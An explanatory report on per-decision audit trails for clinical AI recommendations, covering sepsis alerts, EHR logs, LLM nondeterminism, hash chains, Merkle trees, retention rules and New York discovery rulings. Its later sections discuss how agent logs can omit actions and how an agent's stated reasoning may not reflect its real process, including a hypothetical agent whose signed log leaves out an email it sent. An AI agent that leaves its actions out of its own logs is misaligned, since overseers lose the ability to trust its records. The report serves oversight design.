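# Per-decision audit trails for AI recommendations: what courts, regulators and boards need, and whether the records hold anyone to account

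## What a per-decision record is and who asks for one

A per-decision record stores what information an AI system had when it made one recommendation, what the user saw and what the user did. A recommendation here means an output about a single case that a person weighs before acting, such as a risk score, an alert, a suggested diagnosis or a ranking of job applicants. Hospitals, insurers, lenders and employers use systems that produce such recommendations. The record is kept so that someone who was not involved can later work out what happened.

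Sepsis alerts are a useful example. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record (EHR) software, sells a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's count of 731 hospitals using the second version as of August 2025, and reports a test of that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. A doctor who receives such an alert has good reason to suspect a false alarm, but also knows that missing a real case is dangerous.

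### An alert at 03:12

In an invented case, a hospital's sepsis model gives a patient a risk score of 0.81 out of 1 at 03:12. A nurse acknowledges the alert at 03:14. A physician dismisses it at 03:20, six seconds after opening it. At 09:40 the patient is in septic shock, the most severe stage of sepsis, in which blood pressure collapses, and the family sues 22 months later.

By then nobody is likely to remember those six seconds. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite one large academic health system where pop-up alerts fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients. At that rate, well over a million more would have appeared between the dismissal and the lawsuit. Evidence of what happened at 03:20 will come mostly from records, and hospitals keep most of their records for other purposes.

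### What the hospital keeps already

The chart is the medical record that clinicians write and read, with the patient's vital signs, test results, orders and notes. It would probably include anything the physician typed about the alert, but a doctor who spent six seconds on an alert may well have written nothing. The chart also doesn't reliably show what data the model had at 03:12, because clinicians keep adding to it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of what physicians did after opening alerts, lists capturing a historical snapshot from the EHR as one of its two main challenges.

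The EHR audit log automatically lists who opened, entered or changed what in the chart, and when. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes it as metadata that casual users do not see and that lawyers can use in malpractice cases. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces some entries from an Epic log, and each row has only a worker's ID, a patient's ID, an action and a time. For example, one row shows that worker A selected the medications tab for patient 1 at 2:22:23.

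The audit log would still be useful in the invented case. It would establish the times and show whether the physician had gone through the patient's lab results at 03:10, in which case six seconds might be enough. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* treats a dismissal within one second as probably automatic, and also tries cut-offs of two and three seconds. Six seconds is longer than all three cut-offs and long enough to read a score, but hardly long enough to check it.

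The log does not record why a clinician dismissed an alert. In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed the sepsis alert in Epic's software because it conflicted with their own assessment, the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, it interrupted something urgent, or they were not on the team caring for that patient. A jury might view some of these reasons much more favorably than others, but a bare log could record them all identically. The log also omits anything that happens away from a screen, such as a physician walking over to look at the patient.

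Other documents concern the system in general. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, which cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. Technical documentation from the maker (whoever develops the AI system or sells it under their own name) is a record about the system. It includes model specifications, validation criteria and risk assessments, and it is the same for every patient. A periodic audit of the whole system is just as general. The family could learn from the validation by Wong and colleagues how often such alerts were right at four health systems, but not why this physician dismissed this one.

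Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often what came in between. Brandes wants a record that lets a later reader, using only that record and the items it cites, explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, re-derive it and challenge it. James Alan Miller of TechTarget, a trade publisher, distinguishes an ordinary audit trail, which covers what happened, when, and which user did it, from a "decision trail". The latter adds the evidence available, how the AI interpreted it, what the reviewer saw, what that person accepted or rejected, and who owned the final decision. What the reviewer saw is easy to overlook. If the 03:12 alert displayed only a number, the physician had much less to work with than if it listed a falling blood pressure and a worsening blood test.

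People disagree about whether all this has to be in a single record. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh propose that organisations keep records at each step of a process, with details that depend on the domain, so that others can review individual decisions as well as the whole process. Brandes asks for a single record made at the time of the decision, arguing that a reader cannot tell a later one from a rationalisation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also calls for one record per decision and treats it as "evidence for adjudication", whereas ordinary logging is for debugging.

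The single record is the better design, but a hospital is more likely to have the score in the event log that the model's software writes automatically, the click in the EHR audit log, and the reason, if there is one, in the chart. Together these amount to a per-decision record if somebody can still join them up for one recommendation. After 22 months that may not be possible, because some sites store log data only for a limited period.

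More than one organisation has to keep the pieces of the record. For AI agents, which take series of actions on their own, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers responsible for configuring it and protecting the logs from tampering. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, here the hospital.

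### What a court, a regulator and a board want from it

Suppose the hospital has kept every record. The court would consider whether the nurse and the physician acted reasonably. The family is suing for negligence, which in medicine means care that fell below the legal standard and caused harm. Under Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Medical Malpractice* (2025), the family must prove what the standard was, that the treatment fell below it, that this was a cause of the injury, and how great the harm was.

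Those instructions define the standard of care as the skill and care of the average practitioner in the same specialty at the time of the events. A doctor may choose among several acceptable courses of action, and a bad outcome is not by itself evidence of negligence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, which deals with UK law, argues that declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician is not automatically negligent either. The standard also varies by job. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 504. Standard of Care for Nurses* (2024), a jury compares a nurse with other reasonably careful nurses, so a Californian jury would judge the acknowledgement at 03:14 and the dismissal at 03:20 by different standards.

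The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body that publishes restatements of US law, revised its malpractice standard in 2024. ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that the revision moves away from customary practice towards reasonable medical care, and allows juries in some cases to find that a custom itself falls short. States can choose whether to adopt it, and many courts still rely largely on prevailing practice. The choice of standard could decide a case like this one. If everybody on the ward dismisses sepsis alerts in six seconds, a standard based on custom gives the physician some protection, and the newer standard might give less.

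The burden of proof, the task of persuading the jury, falls mainly on the party that sues. The family must show that each element of their claim is more likely true than not, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Gaps in the record therefore tend to hurt them first. Jurors must judge the physician by what he or she knew or should have known at the time, and a stored copy of the 03:20 screen would be strong evidence of that. The family's lawyers would request the copy in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other. The copy would be much less useful for proving causation, because medical experts would have to assess whether treatment at 03:20 would have prevented shock at 09:40.

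Claims of this kind are only starting to appear. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, relays a report that NHS Resolution, which handles clinical negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. In the US, the health care provider is the liable party in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026).

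A regulator cares less about whether one physician was careless than about whether the system works as approved. A single alert, right or wrong, is weak evidence of that when most alerts are false anyway. So regulators need either many records or, from this one, the details a jury might skip: the software version, the input data and the alert threshold. A score of 0.81 means little without the local settings, because thresholds vary more than one would expect. To reach the same 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, on the same 100-point scale, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients.

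Regulators may also want to know whether the human check was real. The EU's AI Act requires automatic event recording for the systems it classes as high-risk and separately requires human oversight. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that logging can support oversight without satisfying that duty. One reason, according to Janssen (2026) in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, is that a person can intervene only with both the authority and enough time to do so, and a bare log of actions records neither. The log of the nurse's acknowledgement contains a user ID and the time, 03:14, but not whether the nurse could order blood cultures or only pass the alert on.

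The hospital's board needs to know whether the organisation has control of its tools, so it should care less about this dismissal than about how many similar ones there are. Khan and Schnipper's interviews with 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston suggest what a board might find. Clinicians rarely thought the sepsis pop-ups were accurate or informative. A member of the information systems staff called an alert "really good" if clinicians accept it even 20% of the time, and admitted that the hospital had probably slacked on reviewing alerts after launch. A board that hears only that a 20% acceptance rate is "really good" will think the alerts are working well.

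Boards can also take false comfort from secure storage. A tamper-evident log, which lets anyone detect later changes, can prove that nobody altered an entry. Janssen warns boards that it can do so and still leave open what legally relevant fact the entry establishes.

### Why a record is only part of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Different forums demand different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about EU institutions, but the definition also suits other settings, and Chappidi and colleagues apply the model to algorithmic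 systems.

Scholars have argued over whether that last condition belongs in the definition, and Bovens keeps it. Consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone is not enough, since it does not guarantee that any particular forum will look at what is disclosed.

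Giving an account usually has three stages: informing, debating and judging. A per-decision record serves only part of the informing stage. It supplies facts about conduct, but it supplies a justification only if the physician gave one. It may also be false, and a false record passes all four automatic checks that Brandes defined for decision records. Debating and judging require people with the standing to ask questions and the power to act. Even if the hospital holds a perfect record of what happened at 03:20, nobody is held to account if the family never sues, no inspector visits and the board never puts the alert on its agenda.

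Forums are outsiders, so they struggle to tell who contributed what, a problem Bovens calls "many hands". In this case, a nurse, a physician, the hospital that chose the threshold and the maker of the model all contributed. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, hold the person at the top responsible, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. Per-decision records make it easiest to pursue individuals, which could mislead. The records link two people and two times to the alert, but they don't cover the meetings where people set the threshold or let a noisy alert run for years.

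*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses "accountability vacuum" to describe clinical AI where nobody has clearly assigned, or consistently carries out, the work of procuring, validating, monitoring and correcting it. A court or board would have to consult committee minutes, purchase contracts and the maker's documentation to find out who should have done that work.

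## How a recommendation is captured, stored and reconstructed

Software has to save most of a per-decision record when the model runs, because a day later the chart may have changed and the maker may have updated the model.

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a protocol for saving the information needed to reconstruct a recommendation while it is still available. They modelled it on syslog, a format many computer systems use to log events. Each call to a model creates one record with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually a patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. They tried it on four working systems in Switzerland, Vietnam and the US, which provides some evidence of how such records can be useful.

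### From the patient's data to the physician's click

The record starts with the input. The software can copy the values or, for something as large as a scan, save an identifier for retrieving it later. An identifier takes less space, but it is safe only if it leads to the data as they were at the time of the recommendation. If the lab corrects a blood test at 05:00 and the record points only to "latest result", a reader will see the corrected number, which neither the model nor the physician had.

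Models also rarely use raw chart data. Preprocessing software converts units, drops impossible values and fills gaps, often by carrying the last measurement forward. The record should therefore include the values before and after these steps, and the time of each measurement. BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, shows why the times matter. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, its average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last lab measurement aged from under 2 hours to over 22. A doctor could easily be reassured by a low score that reflected old data. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect because it left out the moments when key measurements were missing.

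The next item to record is the model's version and configuration, including the alert threshold. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for hospitals that review AI failures, lists the release date, system prompt, templates, settings and guardrails active at the time, and calls for the version to be verified. A hospital may believe it is running one version when the maker has already installed another.

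The model's output and what the screen showed need separate entries, because they can differ. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came within an hour of admission, when a physician is usually paying close attention anyway, so the hospital stopped notifying physicians of those. The model could then raise an alarm that no doctor received, and a record of the output alone would make it look as if somebody had ignored it. An image of the screen is the most direct evidence, but recording the version of the display template and the values that filled it takes less storage.

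Software can easily log what a user does with a recommendation, but the action is hard to interpret. At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, software logged each tetanus alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. A physician who read an alert and went straight to the patient without interacting with the software would therefore be logged as having ignored it. Clinicians added their own assessments to 1,105 of the 3,406 records. For one patient, these assessments let the researchers distinguish 20 false alarms from five alerts that the clinician had dismissed or doubted in the six hours before the disease became severe.

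These entries come from different machines, so they need a shared identifier. MedLog creates one when the model starts, and every later message (the output, the click, an outcome days afterwards) carries it. Since the first message goes out before any output, a crashed run still leaves a record. Without the identifier, someone would have to match entries by patient and time, which is risky because the model may produce a new score every 15 minutes and the machines' clocks may differ by more than the six seconds in dispute.

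A crash can still destroy entries that the software has not yet saved. MedLog reduces the load on the system through write-behind caching, which holds entries in temporary storage and saves them later. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* takes a more cautious approach, making durable storage an explicit part of each request. This seems worth some delay for a record that may be used in court.

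### What language models and agents add

A sepsis score depends on a limited set of measurements, but a large language model's answer depends on everything in its prompt. That includes the standing instructions from the maker or hospital, the clinician's question, and any notes or guidelines that software retrieved and added. The record must include the full text, because the document collection the software searched may have changed by the time anyone reviews the recommendation. The record must also include the sampling settings, especially the temperature. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token.

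An agent can also search a database or draft an order. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an audit trail for agents that logs each tool call with its parameters, the time and the request that triggered it. The software makes one entry before the action and another when the action finishes or fails, so an interrupted action leaves a trace. MedLog links a chain of steps with a second identifier for the whole run.

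More broadly, auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. Developers therefore need to log the agent's inputs and outputs, as well as how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its choices. However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their audit trails linked. The logs also need protection because they contain users' inputs and other sensitive data.

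When a model runs on someone else's servers, the hospital can save the version name that the server returns but cannot check that it is correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a hardware check for public agencies that award grants. The model runs in a protected area of a processor, and the processor signs a measurement of what it loaded. An outsider can then confirm, without seeing the model, that the approved model and prompt were in place and that nobody changed the output afterwards. A hospital could use the same method only if the maker agreed to run its model that way.

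### Why running the model again may not settle the matter

If only the prompt and model version were saved, replaying the model when a dispute arises should usually reproduce the recommendation of a small scoring model, but it often fails with a language model, even at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so one patient's answer can depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text.

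In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes processing slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

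*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how close a model's top two scores must be for batching to change its choice. It compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps when each text was processed alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 steps (0.19%), and at each of those the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. These rare changes add up over a long answer. On a set of maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gaps between scores reduced that only to 38.1%, with some loss of accuracy. Calculating in 32-bit precision eliminated the changes but took roughly twice the memory and computation.

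Their results also show that testing replay on a single example can mislead. With inputs of 512 tokens, batching did not affect one model's scores at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it affected about half of the steps at two of the three batch sizes. A hospital that tested only the first length would wrongly conclude that its system was reproducible.

Caching, like batching, can make a model answer the same request differently. Servers commonly save the intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when the same text appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step agent tasks, sending requests one at a time. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning it on changed the course of 37.4% of tasks for a model stored at 16-bit precision, and 82.5% for the same model compressed to four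 bits. Restoring the state of the cache made each path repeat exactly, so a log could in principle include that state, but in practice deployments neither report nor control it.

On single-step maths problems, the reuse corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy. That result would satisfy an engineer, but it would do little to reassure a patient whose answer had become wrong.

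Clinical systems can also give different answers to the same question. UC San Diego Health used a language model to extract information for sepsis quality reports, and asked it the same question about the same patient several times. Noori and colleagues found that the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. The system deliberately sampled several answers to take a majority vote, so rounding is probably not the main reason they differed. Still, someone who reran one of those questions two years later could well get a different answer.

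So the deployer has to store the output itself. Replay can still be a useful check, particularly if the record also includes the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities vary negligibly between runs when they are close to 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. If a replay first departs from the stored text where the leading candidates were nearly tied, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If the model had a strong preference at that point, an investigator should ask whether the stored text is genuine and the stated model version is correct.

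### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A stored output is good evidence only if others can tell whether somebody has altered it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

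In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking such fingerprints in order to time-stamp documents. Applied to a log, the link is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

where r_i is the i-th record, h_(i−1) is the fingerprint before it, and || means joining the two end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value. Suppose r_1 is the alert at 03:12, r_2 the nurse's acknowledgement and r_3 the physician's dismissal. If someone later edits r_3, then h_3 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The latest one, called the head, will no longer match a copy that anybody took earlier.

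That copy is essential because computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who controls the whole log can edit r_3 and recalculate the hashes from there on. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents with a log of this kind, acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the head held elsewhere. Cutting off the end of a log is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. The checking function in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that view a user's screen, accepts even an empty log, as its documentation states.

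A chain is also an inefficient way to verify a single record. A reader who has only the head needs every link from the record to the head, which can mean 34 megabytes of fingerprints for a log of about a million records.

A Merkle tree greatly reduces this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains, called the root. A log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that the dismissal at 03:20 is in the log, the hospital supplies that record and the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, one from each level. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. The family's expert hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash in the right order, hashes the pair, and repeats this up to the root. If the final result equals a root that the hospital gave to an outsider earlier,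 the record was in the log at that time.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, cites a 2009 result by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was about 3 kilobytes. The method also suits medicine because the neighbouring hashes do not reveal other patients' records.

This proves only that nobody has changed the record since the hospital committed to the root. If the hospital commits once a day at midnight, somebody has more than 20 hours to alter the 03:20 entry before then. The tree also preserves any errors made at the time of the recommendation, such as the model receiving another patient's blood test or the nurse using a colleague's login.

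### Entries that nobody made

Omissions are harder to detect than edits. A model on a ward might raise 40 alerts one night, and the software logs all 40. On another night the model might raise 41, and the software drops one before logging it. The two logs can be identical, with identical hashes, so no test of the log alone can detect the omission.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no sound procedure can confirm that every action complied with a policy if the auditor reads only records that the audited party made, and that party could have left out a violation. Adding signatures or hash chains does not change this. Zhao also cites a test of the software that runs an agent, in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small and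 used artificial faults, but the result is what we would expect from the proof.

*Mandato* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, claims that an auditor can verify the completeness of the system's log without trusting the operator. Given Zhao's argument, this can be true only of records that entered the log.

The remedy is for an independent system to keep a second record. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. An auditor can compare the two records to look for events missing from the agent's log and for entries with no matching event. A hospital could similarly compare the alerts that the maker's server sent with those that the EHR displayed. A mismatch would still need investigation, because it can have several causes. In Zhao's example, the fourth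 email may have been dropped from the agent's log, sent by the agent through another route, or sent by a person using the same account.

Whether a record-keeper is independent depends on who is in dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service, whose integrity checks assume that Amazon is trustworthy. That assumption fails if Amazon is a party to the case. The same problem arises if the family is suing a hospital whose own IT department runs the model's log, the EHR and the store of past roots.

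Sending the roots to an outside time-stamping service, as *Mandato* does at intervals, protects against later rewriting. It doesn't protect against omissions, because the service receives only fingerprints of what the hospital submits. An omission can be discovered only if somebody else observed the event.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Privacy law, including EU data-protection law, can require hospitals to delete personal data, but deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain just as tampering would. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes two ways to handle this. The operator can keep the Merkle roots and proofs for the deleted records, or accept a cut-off date before which nobody can check the set of records.

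Keeping the personal data outside the chain avoids the problem. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a fingerprint (hash) of the content and the decision, while the content is stored encrypted in a separate column. When the retention period ends, the software clears that column and adds an entry about the deletion to the chain, which still verifies. However, a fingerprint can reveal deleted data that had few possible values. A sepsis score from 0 to 100 has only 101 whole-number values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. A designer can prevent this by combining the data with a long random number before hashing, then deleting that number along with the data.

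In the invented case, the family sued after 22 months. If the hospital had cleared the alert's content after 12 months, a valid chain would still prove that the physician dismissed an alert at 03:20, but neither the family nor anyone else could recover what the alert contained.

### A design from January 2026

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines many of these elements in a three-layer design. The capture layer uses small pieces of software, called emitters, to produce an entry for each event, such as a training run, a deployment or a request to the model. The storage layer adds each entry to an append-only log with a hash chain. The use layer lets an auditor verify the chain, filter entries by model or deployment, and export a selection.

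Most usefully, the design logs people's decisions about the system alongside technical events. A manager who approves a deployment, waives a control or attests to a licence records their name, the reason and the scope of the decision. Such an entry for the sepsis alert's threshold would show who chose it and why.

The design covers individual recommendations in less detail. Its core fields identify the event, time, actor, model, dataset and deployment, with a free-form field for details, but none is specifically for the patient, the screen or the user's response. The example software for live requests saves the response time, hashes of the request and response, and an optional short preview. Hashes can confirm that a copy kept elsewhere matches the original, but they can't be used to recover lost text, so the full prompt and answer need to be stored separately.

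Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library and illustrated it with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts clinical notes. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of speed or storage, and they did not test whether auditors could find anything with the library. Its verifier recalculates the hash chain from its starting value, so it would pass a log with its last hundred entries missing, although the paper states that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. They mention anchoring the log to an outside time-stamping service, which would reveal the missing entries if the auditor checks against the anchor. They acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events and not what caused them.

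### How much storage one hospital would need

In MedLog's trials, the Bern unit produced 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days, or nearly 2,000 a day, because the model ran repeatedly for each patient. The large academic health system had 53,106 pop-up alerts a month, which is a high estimate for a single hospital.

The estimate below assumes 4 kilobytes for a compact record of the inputs, version, output and user action, and 200 kilobytes for an image of the screen. The last row assumes 500 occupied beds and a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 scores per patient a day.

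| What the hospital keeps | Records a year | Storage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction from one intensive care unit, at the Bern rate | 717,000 | 3 GB |
| Every pop-up alert | 637,000 | 2.5 GB |
| Every pop-up alert with a screen image | 637,000 | 130 GB |
| Every sepsis score, including those that raised no alert | 17.5 million | 70 GB |

Even the last row comes to 700 gigabytes over ten years, which fits on one ordinary disk before backups. A Merkle tree over those scores would add less than 2%. The sizes are guesses, but even if they were ten times too low, the disks would be a small expense for a hospital. Long prompts, retrieved documents and agents' traces could take far more space, and Noori and colleagues suggest keeping detailed traces for only a sample of cases or for a shorter time. That is sensible for monitoring a model's average performance, but a lawsuit concerns one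 case, and a hospital that keeps full traces for a random tenth of its cases has a 90% chance of lacking the one it needs.

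## How courts obtain and use these records in malpractice cases

The family's lawyer in the invented case will start with the chart, which patients and their estates can usually obtain without a court's help. The chart may not record the alert at 03:12 or the six-second dismissal, so the lawyer will also need the EHR audit log and the sepsis model's event log. After 22 months, one or both may no longer exist.

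### How long a hospital must keep its logs

The main federal rule is 45 CFR 164.312(b), part of the security regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold or use electronic patient data, but doesn't specify what the log must contain or how long to keep it. The rule covers the server that runs the sepsis model, because the model uses patient data. But a hospital could probably comply with an entry showing that the model read the patient's file at 03:12, without storing the score or what the physician saw.

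Lawyers disagree about how long hospitals must keep these logs. Another HIPAA regulation, 45 CFR 164.316, requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years, including a written record of any activity that the security rules require them to document. Some lawyers say an audit log is such a record. Others say that 164.312(b) only requires a working mechanism, and that the six years apply to the hospital's policies and its reports on log reviews, not to millions of raw entries. The narrower reading seems to fit the wording better, since 164.312(b) uses "record" and not "document", but a cautious hospital will keep the logs for six years anyway.

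The model's event log may disappear much sooner. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, shows only the last 90 days of activity unless the customer arranges to store more.

Once a hospital can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, it has a separate duty to preserve relevant evidence, even if its ordinary schedule would delete it. Its lawyers usually send staff a written instruction to do this, called a litigation hold. The parties often argue later about when the duty began. A hospital might expect a suit from the morning of the septic shock, or only when a law firm writes to it. In the table, a law firm requests the chart eight months after the alert, and the deadlines are New York's.

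| Months after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | A log with 90-day retention loses the alert |
| 8 | A law firm requests the chart, so the hospital should probably expect a suit |
| 12 | A log with one-year retention loses the alert, unless the hospital has stopped the deletion |
| 22 | The family files suit |
| 24 | Deadline for a wrongful death claim, if the patient died that day |
| 26 | Usual deadline for delivering the court papers to the hospital |
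| 30 | Usual deadline for a malpractice claim |
| 72 | A log with six-year retention loses the alert |

With one-year retention, the alert survives if the hospital responds to the law firm's letter by stopping the deletion in month 8. If the hospital waits for the lawsuit, the alert will already have been gone for ten months. With 90-day retention, the alert has been deleted by the time the letter arrives.

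The family's deadline could be longer or shorter in other states. Massachusetts generally allows three years. California allows three years from the injury or one year from its discovery, whichever ends first, so a suit at 22 months is in time only if the family neither knew nor should have known of the negligence before month 10. A log kept for six years is most likely to be missing in children's cases. New York can allow up to ten years for a malpractice claim over a newborn's care, and its hospitals must keep the child's chart until the age of 21, but a hospital may have deleted the log that explains the chart by the time the family sues.

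### What New York courts have ordered

A hospital that has kept the log may still refuse to hand it over. New York entitles each side to everything "material and necessary" to the case, and its courts take "necessary" to mean useful, not indispensable. But hospitals have argued that audit logs are metadata, which plaintiffs should get only if they have a special reason.

In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital*, a trial-court ruling (Justia, 2016), the plaintiff wanted the audit log to find out how involved the attending physician had been while the patient was in the emergency department. The hospital objected that the plaintiff first had to cast doubt on the authenticity of the records it had already produced, but the court ordered it to produce the log. The plaintiff had a specific purpose, and knew the log must exist because federal and New York law required one.

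The leading appellate ruling is the New York Appellate Division's *Vargas v. Lee* (2019). Jose Vargas had foot surgery at Wyckoff Heights Medical Center on 1 May 2012 and later lost the leg below the knee. He and his co-plaintiff alleged that staff had failed to treat his complications in time, and they requested 17 days of the audit trail to establish the timing and substance of his care. The trial court refused in 2015 because they had not shown that the audit trail was necessary and useful. They asked again after a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) revealed that the hospital had given them an incomplete patient file after saying it was complete. The hospital then produced more than 1,400 pages and called the request for the audit trail duplicative and harassing, and the trial court refused again.

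The appeal court reversed that decision and ordered the hospital to produce the log. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2019), the plaintiffs had made the threshold showing, so the hospital had to demonstrate that the request was improper. The hospital argued that some of the log might be useless to the plaintiffs, but did not dispute that it would contain information about Vargas's care.

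The order came in March 2019, nearly seven years after the surgery. If Wyckoff had followed only a six-year retention period, the entries would have expired ten months before the order.

Berman (2019), in *Audit Trail 'Meta Data' Leaves Tell-Tale Signs in Medical Malpractice Actions*, reads *Vargas* as applying to audit trails the liberal discovery policy that New York's highest court set out for social media in 2018. But in *Punter v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corp.* (2021), the appeal court for Manhattan and the Bronx upheld a refusal to order disclosure and said that *Vargas* had applied settled principles without changing the law, according to a 2025 trial ruling on the New York Courts website. The trial judge in *Punter* had distinguished *Vargas* because the *Vargas* plaintiffs already knew that the hospital had withheld part of the record. Under this stricter approach, a plaintiff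 needs more than conjecture that the log will add something. Another 2025 trial ruling found that the plaintiffs had met this standard, but it is hard to show what a document will add when only the other side has seen it.

*Harms*, a wrongful death case in western New York, illustrates the difficulty of obtaining audit logs. In 2023 the appeal court upheld a refusal to compel their production. Counsel Stack's *Harms v. TLC Health Network* reports that the chart already displayed much of the information the plaintiff wanted, and that the defendants had reasonably explained why some of the rest was no longer available. Some of the defendants' representatives had sworn, in essence, that the audit trails were gone. When the plaintiff's lawyers then deposed these representatives, their answers contradicted central parts of the sworn statements and suggested that some of the data might still exist.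 The representatives also did not fully know the hospital's retention policies.

In *Harms v. Lewis* (April 2026), the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld an order requiring the defendants to produce the audit trails from their data storage, their retention policies, an explanation of how the trails were made, and witnesses who understood them. The court said that a plaintiff can obtain audit trails by raising legitimate questions about whether a defendant has withheld or altered records.

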